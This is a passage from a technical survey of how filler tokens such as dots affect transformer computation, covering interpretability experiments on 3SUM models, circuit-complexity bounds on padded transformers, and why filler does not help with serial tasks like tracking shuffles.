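Two later experiments on larger models show how that can happen. *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, on 3,000 synthetic word problems with a pause token after each step of the solution. A simple classifier could then decode the current step from the vector at the full stop just before each pause 28% of the time, about twice as often as in a model trained without pauses. The paper suggests this is because the model no longer has to predict the first word of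 the next step at the full stop, which leaves room in the vector for other information. This change occurs at the full stop and requires no computation at the pause.

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), filler helped even in a setting where the benefit could not come from computation specific to the question. The filler may instead have changed how the model distributed its attention or moved the answer to a more favourable position.

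In two studies, researchers looked inside small 3SUM models to find out what the dots do.

### Removing dots from a frozen model

Pfau and colleagues started with a model trained on lists of 14 three-digit tuples, with 184 dots before the answer. They froze everything except the last attention layer, then retrained that layer to give the answer after fewer dots, separately for each number of dots. Accuracy rose steadily with more dots and reached 98% with 60% of them, or about 110.

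The frozen layers could not adapt to the shorter row of dots. Because of causal masking, cutting dots from the end also doesn't change the vectors these layers compute at the remaining dots. The retrained layer therefore had to use what the original model had already computed. It needed retraining because the model had learned to answer after 184 dots, and the unfamiliar format alone might have lowered its accuracy.

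Accuracy rises steadily as more dots are included, which suggests that useful results are spread over many dots. Removing dots would have made no difference if the model had finished its search at the input tuples. If it had put the answer together only at the final dot, accuracy would have stayed low until all the dots were present.

Pfau and colleagues expected about half of the dots to be enough, because they had provided about two dots per pair and the model needs to add each pair only once.

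This explanation assumes that the model handles one pair per dot and finishes about halfway along the row. But a model that used two tokens per pair, as the written solutions do, would need the whole row to handle all 91 pairs. The table gives the share of the 364 triples that each layout would check if the pairs come in alphabetical order and the row is cut from the end.

| Dots kept | Triples checked, one dot per pair | Triples checked, two dots per pair |
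|---|---|---|
| 46 (25%) | 67% | 39% |
| 92 (50%) | 100% | 67% |
| 110 (60%) | 100% | 77% |
| 184 (100%) | 100% | 100% |

If a model with 110 dots used two dots per pair, it would miss almost a quarter of the triples. Its accuracy would probably be a little under 90%, since it would still be right about the lists without a match. The measured 98% fits one dot per pair better. However, the model can also add some pairs at the positions of the tuples, which could make up for some of the missed triples.

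### The control, and what the retrained layer adds

A retrained layer may compute part of the answer itself instead of just reading it from the dots. It had limited scope to do so here because it was the last layer, where only the output at the answer position affects the prediction. Attention from that position can pick out a dot that holds the result 00, but there is no further layer in which to add up dozens of pairs and then search for their third tuples. Even so, a retrained layer might do better with more dots, whatever they contained.

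As a control, Pfau and colleagues repeated the test on lists of ten single digits, which another model had learned to solve without any intermediate tokens. The retrained layer reached 100% accuracy with 2% of the dots, or about two dots, the smallest number they tried. They suspect that the layer needed none. Retraining on fewer dots therefore does not lower accuracy by itself.

Nearly all random lists of ten single digits contain a match. If most of the control's lists did too, the retrained layer could have scored close to 100% by always answering True, which would make the control weaker.

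Pfau and colleagues report a better comparison in their appendix. They trained nine models on a mixture of dots and instance-adaptive solutions, and eight did not benefit from the dots. The exception, trained on lists of ten three-digit tuples, scored above 95%. Always answering True would not explain this score, because random lists of this kind seldom contain a match. The model still scored 93% with only a tenth of its dots, so a model can do well when given dots yet barely rely on them. By contrast, the model trained on lists of 14 needed more than half of its dots to reach 98%.

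The test decodes only the final True or False from the dots, so it cannot identify the intermediate results that lead to that answer. These could be pair sums, but the hidden state at each dot could instead record whether a match had occurred at any earlier dot. Accuracy would rise with the number of dots in either case. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to predict the sum of a particular pair from the hidden state at a particular dot, but Pfau and colleagues report no such experiment.

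### Reading the dots with the logit lens

In December 2024, Bharadwaj looked for the intermediate results themselves. He trained a model of the same size and design on 10 million problems for five epochs and set aside 2,000 more for testing. Half of the examples contained written solutions and the rest contained dots.

He then applied the logit lens. A transformer normally multiplies the vector from its last layer by an output matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the vector from an earlier layer *l*:

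$$\mathbf{z}^l = \mathbf{h}^l \, \mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}$$

The highest scores in **z** belong to the tokens that the model would favour if it stopped at that layer.

| Layer | Tokens with the highest scores at the dots |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Mostly numbers, from both the input and the intermediate calculations |
| 3 | Numbers, with dots beginning to take first place |
| 4 | Dots in first place, often with a number second |

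Bharadwaj concludes that the model does the calculation in its early layers and then overwrites the result with a dot because training rewards it for predicting one.

The second-ranked tokens he prints look like pair sums. One row begins with nine entries, labeled for tuples 1 to 8 and then 0, each label followed by a single digit. In a list of ten tuples, the first would also form nine pairs. The next entries appear to continue with the second tuple's pairs. This is the shortened format of Pfau and colleagues' parallel solutions.

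Bharadwaj describes his data differently. He writes that the lists had seven tuples and that the solutions were instance-adaptive, in which case they would name triples instead of pairs. But the printed output suggests that at least this sample came from parallel solutions to longer lists. The length affects what the readings mean, because a small model may not need dots at all for seven tuples, and the numbers at the dots could then be irrelevant to its answer. Pfau and colleagues did find that dots improved accuracy with ten three-digit tuples.

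### Recovering the written solution

Bharadwaj also changed how the model generates text. Whenever a dot had the highest score, he appended the highest-scoring token that was not a dot, and the model continued from there. In his summary of the study, he reports that the True or False answers matched those after ordinary dots in 100% of cases. When he replaced the dots with random tokens from the vocabulary, the answers matched much less often.

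The 100% figure measures agreement between two sets of answers, not the accuracy of the recovered sums, which Bharadwaj does not report. The method may also produce a new written solution instead of uncovering a hidden one. Once a number replaces the first dot, the text looks like the beginning of a written solution, and the model learned to continue those from half of its training examples. If the model can solve the problem in both formats, its answers will match even if the dots and the written text involve different calculations.

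The readings at undisturbed dots avoid this problem, but training on a mixture affects them too. Because the same layers process both kinds of example, they may compute the next entry of the written solution at every position, even if the answer after a row of dots doesn't depend on it. Rank also doesn't measure probability. If the model is almost certain that the next token is a dot, the number in second place has a probability close to zero.

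Random tokens are a weak baseline because they could disrupt the model in many ways. Inserting sums from a different problem would better test whether the content of the recovered text matters. Bharadwaj calls the output after random replacement incoherent, but parts of it agree with the output from his method. In both samples, the labels 3, 2 and 5 appear in a row, followed by the digits 6, 6 and 1 respectively. If the two samples come from the same problem, the model was still computing some of the same sums despite the random text, as one would expect of a parallel solution.

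A reader who replied to the summary argued that the training gave the model little reason to reorganise its calculation. One dot replaced each written token, so the model could keep the same procedure and change only its output. The reader suggested using fewer dots than written tokens to see how much the hidden solution changes. Pfau and colleagues' frozen model gives a partial answer. It found nearly all the matches with 60% of its dots, but should have missed many if it had followed the written solution token by token. But the two studies used different models, which may have learned different layouts.

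### Testing whether the answer depends on the sums

*PatchLens* (2026) classifies the logit lens as an observational method because it reads a model's vectors without changing them. Activation patching is an interventional method that replaces a vector with one from another run. A change in the output shows that the model uses something in the replaced vector. Bharadwaj changed the model's input tokens, and Pfau and colleagues removed whole dots, but neither study edited the vector at a dot. Pfau and colleagues also retrained the last layer after removing the dots, so their test does not show how the original model uses any particular dot.

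Patching can test the proposed algorithm. Suppose one list contains a match and another of the same length does not. After the search for the third tuple, a dot where the algorithm has found the match holds 00. Copying that dot's vector to the same dot in the other list should change the answer from False to True. Changing True to False is harder, because the algorithm finds each match at three dots and the experimenter would have to replace the vectors at all three.

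Brauer and colleagues did transplants of this kind in two large models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They mention no causal study of the 3SUM model in their review of earlier work, and none seems to have appeared since.

A change in the answer would not be conclusive either. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* cautions, based on patching experiments on a large Qwen model, that vectors in early layers may steer later computation without containing the useful result. A stricter test for 3SUM would change the sum itself. Suppose a list of two-digit tuples has no match but includes the tuple 20, and two other tuples in it sum to 90. If an experimenter changed the sum at that pair's dot to 80 before the model searched for the third tuple, the model should find 20 and answer True. Changing it to a sum that no tuple in the list completes should leave the answer at False.

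## What filler tokens add: more parallel computation at fixed depth

Filler dots let a transformer do more computation in parallel, but they don't add layers. Theorists study the same constraint in Boolean circuits, where the number of gates can grow with the input while the number of sequential steps stays fixed. Between 2023 and 2026, they used circuits to work out which problems a transformer with filler tokens can solve. They know much less about transformers without filler. That gap matters for 3SUM because one version of the task doesn't need filler at any length.

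### Circuits of fixed depth

A Boolean circuit passes a string of zeros and ones through a network of gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, which measures how much hardware it needs. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Depth measures how long the circuit takes to run, because gates on the same level can work at the same time.

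Each circuit handles inputs of a single length, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each length *n*. AC0 is the class of problems solvable by a circuit family with constant depth, size at most polynomial in *n*, and AND and OR gates that can take any number of inputs. For example, a circuit can check whether a string of bits contains two neighbouring 1s by using an AND gate for each neighbouring pair and one OR gate to combine the results. This circuit has *n* gates, and its depth is two for any string length.

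3SUM is in AC0 too. A small circuit can check whether three digits add up to 0 modulo 10. A list of 12 three-digit tuples contains 220 triples of tuples, so the full circuit uses 660 of these checks (three per triple), 220 AND gates (one per triple) and one OR gate. Longer lists need more gates, but the depth stays the same.

TC0 also allows threshold gates, which output 1 if the number of ones among their inputs exceeds a set value. A majority gate is a threshold gate set at half. Threshold gates can count, which AC0 circuits cannot do for inputs of unlimited length. Parity, the problem of deciding whether the number of ones is odd, is therefore in TC0 but not in AC0. To compute the parity of a string of *n* bits, a threshold circuit can use one gate for each number *j* from 1 to *n*. Each gate tests whether the string has at least *j* ones. If there are five, the first five gates output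 1 and the others 0. Adding the outputs with alternating signs gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. An even number of ones gives 0.

Transformers resemble threshold circuits because attention can count. A head that spreads its weight evenly over *n* positions computes an average, which is a count divided by *n*.

### Nested quantifiers

Logicians describe the same classes through formulas about positions in the input. "There is a position *i* that holds a 1" has one quantifier. "There is a position *i*, and a later position *j*, that hold the same token" has two, one inside the other. The quantifier depth of a formula is the largest number of quantifiers nested in this way. Written directly, 3SUM has a depth of three:

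$$\exists i\, \exists j\, \exists k \; \left( i < j < k \;\wedge\; x_i + x_j + x_k = \mathbf{0} \pmod{10} \right)$$

The condition on the order ensures that the three tuples are different and that each triple appears only once.

Pfau and colleagues use quantifier depth to characterise the problems where filler should help. They argue that *n*^*k* filler tokens are enough for a problem of depth *k*, given suitable position encodings, because the tokens can go through all the values of the quantified variables. They also expect a single pass without filler to fail on many deeply nested problems. They test 3SUM because its formula has a depth greater than two.

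### Why dots keep a transformer inside TC0

A theorem that Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal published in 2023 sets an upper limit on what filler can do. For any transformer with a fixed number of layers and numbers of about log *n* bits, some threshold circuit of constant depth and polynomial size computes the same output. The theorem covers one pass over *n* tokens, and Pfau and colleagues extend it to inputs followed by filler.

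Suppose the circuit for *m* tokens needs *m*³ gates, and the input consists of *n* tokens followed by *n*² dots. Then *m* is *n* + *n*², which is at most 2*n*², so the circuit needs at most 8*n*⁶ gates. This is still a polynomial in *n*, and the depth has not changed. The same holds for any polynomial number of dots, because a polynomial of a polynomial is a polynomial. Filler tokens therefore cannot help a fixed-depth transformer solve problems outside TC0.

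### Storing every assignment in a filler token

In 2024, nobody had proved that a transformer with filler could solve every problem in TC0, or even every problem in AC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that polynomially many filler tokens are enough for all of TC0. Because the upper limit rules out anything beyond TC0, such transformers can solve exactly the problems in that class.

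The construction starts from a formula with *k* variables. Each variable can stand for any of *n* positions, so there are *n*^*k* assignments, and each gets its own filler token. The transformer then evaluates the formula from the inside outwards. At every stage, each token's residual stream stores whether the current part of the formula is true under that token's assignment.

The feed-forward part of a layer handles AND, OR and NOT, since the values they combine are already at the same token. Quantifiers require attention. To resolve "there exists *k*", a token attends to the *n* tokens that agree with it on all the other variables, averages their truth values and checks whether the result is above 1/(2*n*). A single true value is enough, because it brings the average to 1/*n*. For "for all", the average has to exceed 1 − 1/(2*n*). Each connective or quantifier takes one layer, so the number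 of layers depends on the formula, not on the length of the input.

For the list A01 B10 C73 D27, the 3SUM formula has 4³ = 64 assignments. If the filler tokens are numbered from 0, each token's number can specify its assignment. Token 27, for instance, is 1 × 16 + 2 × 4 + 3, which gives the indices 1, 2 and 3 for the tuples B10, C73 and D27. Attention brings these tuples to the token, and the feed-forward part checks their order and sum.

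| Stage | What each token stores | Tokens that store True |
|---|---|---|
| Condition checked | Whether its own three tuples are in order and sum to 00 | 1 (B, C, D) |
| "There exists *k*" resolved | Whether any later tuple completes its first two | 4 (all with B and C as the first two) |
| "There exists *j*" resolved | Whether any later pair completes its first tuple | 16 (all with B first) |
| "There exists *i*" resolved | Whether the list contains a match | 64 |

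At the end, every token holds the answer, so the last position can read it from any of them.

Causal masking complicates this procedure. Token 24, which stands for B, C and A, needs the result from token 27 that D completes B and C, but it cannot attend to token 27 because that token comes later in the row. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore repeat the row of filler once for each layer and let each copy attend to the one before it. This multiplies the number of tokens by the number of layers, which is constant, so the total still grows as *n*^*k*.

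### The obstacle from 2024

The main obstacle to this result was the predicate bit(*i*, *j*) in the usual logical definition of TC0. It is true if the *j*-th binary digit of the number *i* is 1, and it was unclear how a transformer with filler could compute it for every position. Merrill and Sabharwal avoided the problem by using an equivalent logic from 1990 that replaces bit with a paired majority quantifier, "for more than half of all pairs (*i*, *j*)". Attention can evaluate this quantifier in almost the same way as "there exists", by averaging over the tokens that agree on all variables except *i* and *j* and comparing the result with one half.

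The construction also addresses Pfau and colleagues' doubt about computing remainders at every position. Merrill and Sabharwal rely on their earlier proof that a fixed number of layers can compute quotients and remainders. Their transformer has no position encodings and computes positions from the causal mask.

However, this transformer is idealised. Each attention head puts all its weight on the highest-scoring positions, split equally if there is a tie. A real head can come close to this at any given input length, but the same head becomes less accurate as the input grows.

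### Cubic and quadratic amounts of filler

For a list of 14 tuples, the general construction takes 2,744 filler tokens, before it repeats the row to get around causal masking. The algorithm Pfau and colleagues propose needs only 91, one for each pair of tuples. The two methods differ in how they treat the last quantifier.

The general construction has to work for any condition on *i*, *j* and *k*, so it tests every combination at a separate token. In 3SUM, a dot that holds the sum of two tuples can look up the third by attending to the *n* inputs, so checking "there exists *k*" needs no extra tokens. This works because a single query can express the condition "equals 10". If the task used an arbitrary table of permitted triples instead, the acceptable third tuples for a given pair might share no feature that one query could pick out.

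A formula with *k* variables never needs more than *n*^*k* tokens, but a particular problem may need far fewer. The general theorems do not give the minimum for any specific problem.

### Where filler is provably stronger

Even if transformers with filler can solve everything in TC0, transformers without it might too. London and Kanade tried to rule this out. They also used a different method to prove their own exact descriptions of what transformers with filler can solve. In their construction, filler tokens stand for the gates and wires of a circuit, and the position encodings specify how these connect. Two transformer layers reproduce one level of the circuit. In the first, wire tokens copy the values that earlier gates computed, and in the second, each gate token combines the values on its wires.

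The transformer's computational power then depends on its numerical precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. With polynomially many filler tokens, it has exactly the power of AC0 if the precision stays constant as the input grows, and the power of TC0 if the precision grows with log *n*. The constant-precision model cannot reproduce threshold gates because a fixed number of bits cannot hold a count that keeps increasing.

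| Precision | Models for different lengths | Problems solvable with polynomially many filler tokens | Is filler provably stronger than no filler? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | May be unrelated | All of AC0 | Yes |
| Constant | Built by one efficient program | All of AC0 | Only for a fixed number of layers, and with more than polynomially many tokens |
| Grows with log *n* | Either | All of TC0 | Not known |

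The proof for the first row compares circuit sizes. A circuit whose size stays below some fixed power of *n* can reproduce the transformer without filler. But for any fixed power of *n*, AC0 contains problems that require larger circuits, so the transformer cannot solve some of them. This circuit-size result applies when the circuits for different input lengths can be unrelated to one another.

In practice, people want one procedure that builds the model for every input length. For that case, London and Kanade had to use a weaker result about circuits, and their proof needs 2^((log *n*)^*c*) filler tokens. With *c* = 2 and an input of 1,024 tokens, that is 2^100, whereas *n*² would be about a million.

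At logarithmic precision, proving that filler tokens let a transformer solve more problems would require showing that some problems in TC0 need large circuits, which is a long-standing open question. The best general bounds show only that some problems need slightly more than *n* wires. A circuit that reproduces a transformer already has at least *n*² wires, because attention connects every position with every other, so these bounds cannot separate transformers with filler tokens from those without.

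Unfortunately, the setting without a proof is the more realistic one. Precision counts as low only when it is below log₂ *n* bits for an input of *n* tokens, so 16-bit numbers qualify only when the input is longer than 65,536 tokens. The 3SUM sequences had about 200. London and Kanade ran their experiments at higher precision because testing low precision would have required unrealistically long inputs or very coarse numbers, and models with such coarse numbers trained poorly.

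They also proved that filler tokens cannot replace layers. At constant precision, adding enough layers always lets transformers with polynomially many filler tokens solve more problems.

### Which assumptions matter

These theorems make different assumptions about attention, precision and vector size. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) varied these assumptions in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* to find out which ones affect the result. With polynomially many filler tokens, only precision and depth affected it. Merrill and Sabharwal's idealised attention and the ordinary softmax attention of real models led to the same classes of problems, as long as the sharpness of the softmax could depend on input length.

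Vector size doesn't change which class a model reaches either, provided that each token has at least about log *n* bits in total, enough to tell *n* positions apart. A model with constant precision stays within AC0 even if its vectors grow polynomially with the input. But a model whose precision grows with log *n* reaches TC0 with vectors of constant size, and further precision adds nothing. Depth does matter, since a transformer that repeats its layers more often on longer inputs can go beyond both classes.

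The proofs assume fixed-point arithmetic and make heavy use of rounding, so they may not hold for the floating-point numbers that real models use.

Svete and colleagues also conjecture that models without filler cannot solve all of AC0 or TC0 if the number of bits per token grows only with log *n*, unless circuits of one fixed polynomial size are enough for the whole class. Theorists have not ruled out that possibility in every setting. The conjecture was still open as of May 2026.

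### Whether 3SUM needs filler

London and Kanade's argument shows that AC0 contains problems too large for a transformer without filler, but it doesn't show that 3SUM is one of them. The circuit for 3SUM has on the order of *n*³ gates for tuples of fixed size, which may be well within the limit for such a transformer.

Pfau and colleagues expect difficulty because 3SUM involves about *n*³ combinations and an attention layer relates only *n*² pairs of positions. The closest formal result is the theorem by Sanford and colleagues about Match3, the version of the task with whole numbers modulo *M*. Let a single attention layer have *H* heads, each working with vectors of *m* numbers at *p* bits. The theorem rules out that this layer solves Match3 on all long lists if

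$$m \, p \, H \;\le\; \frac{c \, n}{\log \log n}, \qquad M \ge n + 1$$

where *c* is a constant. The size of the layer therefore has to grow almost in proportion to the list.

The proof turns the layer into a conversation between two people, Alice and Bob, who each hold a set and want to know whether the sets have an element in common. In the worst case, they have to exchange about as many bits as there are possible elements. Sanford and colleagues encode the two sets in a list that starts with 0. If Alice's set contains the element *i*, her half of the list includes the number *i*, and if Bob's set contains it, his half includes *M* − *i*. The leading 0 then belongs to a matching triple exactly when both sets contain the same element, because 0 + *i* + (*M* − *i*) = *M*. (Strictly, the proof needs a version of Match3 in which the 0 cannot be reused.)

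To compute the output at the first position, Alice and Bob only need to tell each other what the attention heads gather from each half of the list. That takes a number of bits roughly proportional to *mpH*. If *mpH* were much smaller than *n*, they could solve their problem with less communication than it requires, so the layer must be large.

This theorem does not explain why the small 3SUM model failed without dots. That model has four layers, and Sanford and colleagues point out that two are enough for the special lists in their proof. The first layer can look for a partner for each number, and the second can check whether any number has one. The sizes don't fit either, because the heads in one layer of the small model use 384 numbers in total, so at 16 bits *mpH* is 6,144, while the list has only 12 tuples.

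Sanford and colleagues conjecture a similar limit for transformers with several layers, where the product of *m*, *p*, *H* and the number of layers *D* must grow at least as fast as some power of *n*. Their informal argument considers random lists, half of which contain a planted triple. A position can gain information about only a limited number of inputs per layer, so after *D* layers it has information about at most about *mpHD* of them. Until some position has information about two members of the triple, nothing distinguishes them from the other numbers. If *mpHD* is much smaller than the square root of *n*, it is unlikely that any position will have information about two members.

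Their paper also describes how a large enough transformer could solve Match3 without filler. At every position, each layer copies as many pairs as fit into the vector, checks whether the number at that position completes any of them, and then makes room for the next batch. A vector of 384 numbers has space for 191 pairs, and a list of 12 numbers has only 66 pairs, so one layer with a single head of that width would be enough if its feed-forward part could compute any function. Real feed-forward networks are limited, but the construction shows that existing theory is far from ruling out an answer without filler at length 12.

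In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) have since proved a lower bound for transformers with several layers and causal masking. The bound is for applying a series of functions one after another, so it concerns sequential steps and does not settle the conjecture about Match3.

### Counting values instead of comparing tuples

If the number of digits *d* is fixed, there are only 10^*d* different tuples. Whether a list contains a match depends only on how often each tuple occurs, not on their positions in the list. This follows directly from the definition of 3SUM, though neither Pfau and colleagues nor Sanford and colleagues discuss it.

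If each number has one digit, it is enough to count how many times each of the ten digits appears in the list. Ignoring order, 22 combinations of three digits sum to 0 modulo 10, such as 1 + 2 + 7 or 3 + 3 + 4. The answer is True if the list contains all three digits of any combination, counting repeats. For example, 3 + 3 + 4 requires two 3s and a 4, and 0 + 0 + 0, the only combination that uses the same digit three times, requires three 0s.

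A transformer can do this without filler. If a head at the last position attends equally to the whole list, it averages the ten digit slots of the input vectors, which gives each digit's count divided by *n*. The feed-forward part can then test the 22 combinations. The numbers need enough precision to distinguish 1/*n* from zero, but otherwise the network can stay the same size for lists of any length.

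The same method works for three digits, with 1,000 counts and 167,167 combinations. That would take a much larger network than the one Pfau and colleagues trained, but its size would still not depend on the length of the list. So for any fixed *d*, a transformer of constant size can solve 3SUM at every length without filler.

This also undermines the argument from quantifier depth. With *d* fixed, the formula for 3SUM can be replaced by a list of statements about individual values, such as "there is a 1, there is a 2 and there is a 7". These quantifiers stand side by side instead of inside one another. The hardest case is a list that contains the zero tuple three times, and even that takes only two nested quantifiers:

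$$\exists j \; \left( x_j = \mathbf{0} \;\wedge\; \exists i\,(i < j \wedge x_i = \mathbf{0}) \;\wedge\; \exists k\,(k > j \wedge x_k = \mathbf{0}) \right)$$

The depth of three therefore depends on the formula used to express the problem, since another has a depth of two.

3SUM could become too hard for transformers without filler only if *d* grows with *n*. The theorem about Match3 requires *M* to be at least *n* + 1, so the range of possible numbers grows with the list. For tuples, this means *d* has to grow at least as fast as log₁₀ *n*. Random lists also become too easy as *n* grows if *d* stays fixed. At three digits, a random list of 30 tuples already has about a 98% chance of containing a match.

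When *d* grows, the formula needs another quantifier to express that the sum is zero "for every digit". The general construction then takes more than *n*³ filler tokens, though still polynomially many. The pair-based algorithm still needs only one dot per pair, but each vector must hold more digits.

At the list lengths in the experiments, counting is a shortcut for one-digit tuples but not for longer ones. A list of ten digits has 45 pairs but only ten possible values, which fits the finding that the small model could solve such lists without dots, though it might have done so by mostly answering True. Three-digit tuples have 1,000 possible values, and a list would need 46 tuples before it had more pairs than that. At length 12, a list has only 66 pairs, so comparing tuples takes far less computation than counting. The small model also could not have kept 1,000 separate counts in a vector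 of 384 numbers.

### What a model can express and what it learns

All these theorems concern what a transformer can express, meaning whether some setting of its parameters solves the problem. Training might never find that setting. London and Kanade state that their results do not cover learning, as do Svete and colleagues.

The experiments measure what models learn, so the gap at length 12 supports the claim that filler made the solution easier to find. The stronger claim that 3SUM requires filler is unproven for models with more than one layer. It is false for lists of any length if each item has a fixed number of digits and the model can be as large as that number requires.

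Pfau and colleagues recognise this gap and suggest that a realistic estimate of when a small transformer fails should start from what it can learn. They cite Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin's work on sensitivity. A function is sensitive if small changes to the input often change the output, and transformers have trouble learning such functions. 3SUM is partly sensitive. If a list of 12 three-digit tuples contains exactly one match, changing any of the nine digits in that match almost always turns the answer from True to False, while changing any of the other 27 digits usually doesn't change it.

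## Why filler tokens do not solve long serial problems

Filler tokens help with 3SUM because no pair sum depends on another, so a transformer can compute them in parallel. Tracking objects through repeated shuffles is different because each shuffle acts on the arrangement left by the previous one. The obvious method takes one sequential step per shuffle, and filler tokens add no sequential steps. Some problems of this kind have a shortcut that fits more of the work into a few layers, but others have no known shortcut.

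### Tracking five objects

Suppose five objects, A to E, stand in a row, and each shuffle swaps two of them.

| Shuffle | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 1. Swap positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2. Swap positions 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3. Swap positions 1 and 5 | E C A D B |
| 4. Swap positions 3 and 4 | E C D A B |

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) includes this swap-tracking task, and the simplest chain of thought for it lists the full arrangement after every swap. A model that writes this chain only has to apply one swap at a time to the latest arrangement, and it can use all its layers for each swap. The same small model can therefore track ten swaps or a thousand, as long as it makes no mistakes.

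With dots, the model has to perform each successive step in a later layer instead. If the model applies the first swap in layer 1, a dot can apply the second in layer 2 and the third in layer 3. A four-layer model that applies one swap per layer can therefore track at most four swaps, however many dots it has.

### Merging shuffles in pairs

However, a model can combine shuffles instead of applying them one at a time. The first two swaps in the table combine into a single rule: position 1 receives the object from position 2, position 2 the one from position 3, and position 3 the one from position 1. Swaps 3 and 4 also combine into one rule, which the model can work out without knowing the arrangement after swap 2. One layer could therefore merge swaps 1 and 2 at one token position and swaps 3 and 4 at another, and the next layer could merge the two results into a rule for all four.

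Each round doubles the number of shuffles that a rule covers. If a layer can do one round, three layers cover eight shuffles, and *L* layers cover 2^*L*. Dots don't help with this method because the number of rules halves with every round, so the positions of the shuffles already provide enough room.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer can do this kind of merging for any task with a fixed number of states. Tracking five objects is such a task, because they have 120 possible arrangements. By their calculation, 32 layers are enough for sequences of 107 symbols, and 80 layers are enough for about 440,000. That is roughly four layers for each doubling in length, rather than one layer per round, but the length a transformer can handle still grows exponentially with depth. A trained model may not reach these lengths.

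More dots could speed up the merging slightly by letting a layer combine more than two shuffles at once. The model could use each dot to check whether the shuffles produce one possible path of an object, such as "starts at 1, moves to 4, then to 2". A group of *m* shuffles has 5^(*m*+1) possible paths, so each shuffle added to the group multiplies the number of dots by five. Merging in pairs tracks 10,000 shuffles in 14 rounds without any dots. Doing it in four rounds would require merging ten at a time, which takes about 49 million dots for each group of ten.

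A cleverer use of dots is unlikely to avoid this limit. A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot track arbitrarily many shuffles using only polynomially many dots if TC0 is smaller than NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in depth proportional to log *n*.

### When merging does not help

Merging works here because the combined effect of any number of shuffles is still a rule with five entries. A computer can also evaluate a general Boolean circuit in steps, one level of gates at a time, but the combined effect of several levels does not stay small. With two-input gates, the number of inputs a gate can depend on doubles with each level, reaching 1,024 at the tenth. Listing that gate's output for every combination of inputs would take 2^1024 entries. Nobody knows a general way to compress these rules, so even a computer with many processors has to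 work through a deep circuit more or less level by level.

Both problems count as serial, but in different senses. Tracking five objects probably lies outside TC0, in which case a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do it for inputs of every length. It is still easy to parallelise, since merging handles a million shuffles in 20 rounds. Circuit evaluation is probably serial in a stronger sense. If polynomially many processors could solve it in time that grows only like a power of log *n*, they could do the same for every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Problems that can be parallelised this way form the class NC, and those solvable in polynomial time form P. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ.

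| Problem | Beyond a fixed number of layers with polynomially many dots? | Resists large parallel speed-ups? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding digits modulo 7 | No | No |
| Tracking five objects | Yes, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | No |
| Finding out whether a route exists in a network of one-way roads | Yes, if TC0 ≠ NL | No |
| Evaluating a circuit | Yes, if TC0 ≠ P | Yes, if NC ≠ P |

Pfau and colleagues do not expect dots to let a transformer compose shuffles or find a route through a graph. Finding a route is among the hardest problems in NL, the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with very little memory.

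Circuits of fixed depth can track shuffles of four or fewer objects, because the algebraic structure of these shuffles reduces the task to simpler counting problems. David Barrington proved in 1986 that every problem in the class NC1 can be translated into a sequence of shuffles of five objects, so tracking those shuffles is as hard as any problem in that class.

### How much a written chain adds

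In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a transformer gains from chains of thought of different lengths. Their model has a fixed number of layers, precision that grows with log *n*, and slightly idealised attention and normalisation.

| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
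| About log *n* | At most the problems that need memory proportional to log *n* |
| About *n* | All finite-state tracking, including the five objects |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P, including circuit evaluation |

For the last two rows, they showed that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, with one written token per step. Each token records what the machine writes and how it moves along its tape. Attention then adds up the earlier moves to find the machine's current position and looks up what the machine last wrote there. Finding a route through a network takes a chain of tokens whose length grows with the square of the input's length.

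Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for circuits in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. A transformer with *T* written steps can reproduce any circuit with *T* gates, even at constant precision. Each written token is the output of one gate, and the position encoding specifies the next gate's type and where its inputs are. To compute "(not *x*₁) and *x*₂", for example, the model first writes the value of "not *x*₁", then reads it back together with *x*₂ and writes the final result. The model therefore computes only one gate per pass, however deep the circuit is.

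Li and colleagues also explain why very short chains add little. If each token is a zero or a one, there are only 1,024 possible chains of ten tokens. A circuit can check all of them in parallel, find the one the model would have written, and use the answer that follows it. For an input of length *n*, a TC0 circuit can do this for chains of about log *n* tokens. Since polynomially many filler tokens are enough for all of TC0, a model could in principle use dots to test every possible short chain instead of writing one out. A chain of 1,000 tokens has 2^1000 possible versions, which is far too many to test this way.

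These results depend on unproven assumptions whenever they place a problem outside TC0. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved without any such assumption that longer chains solve more problems. Their theorem states that

$$\mathrm{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathrm{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon})$$

for any reasonable function *r*(*n*) of at least *n* and any ε above zero, where CoT(*r*(*n*)) is the class of problems that transformers can solve with on the order of *r*(*n*) written steps. A chain of about *n*^1.01 steps can therefore solve problems that a chain of about *n* steps cannot. The proof starts from the known fact that Turing machines solve more problems when they have more time. Translating between transformers and Turing machines is costly, so this alone only separates chains of length *n* from chains of length *n*⁹. Le and colleagues close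 the gap by showing that if a small increase in length added nothing, a slightly larger one would add nothing either. Repeating the argument eventually contradicts the separation they already have. The theorem does not cover chains shorter than the input.

### Training on serial tasks

Li and colleagues tested their theory by training transformers of different depths, with vectors of 512 numbers and eight attention heads. Each model trained for a million steps on batches of 64 new problems. There were four tasks:

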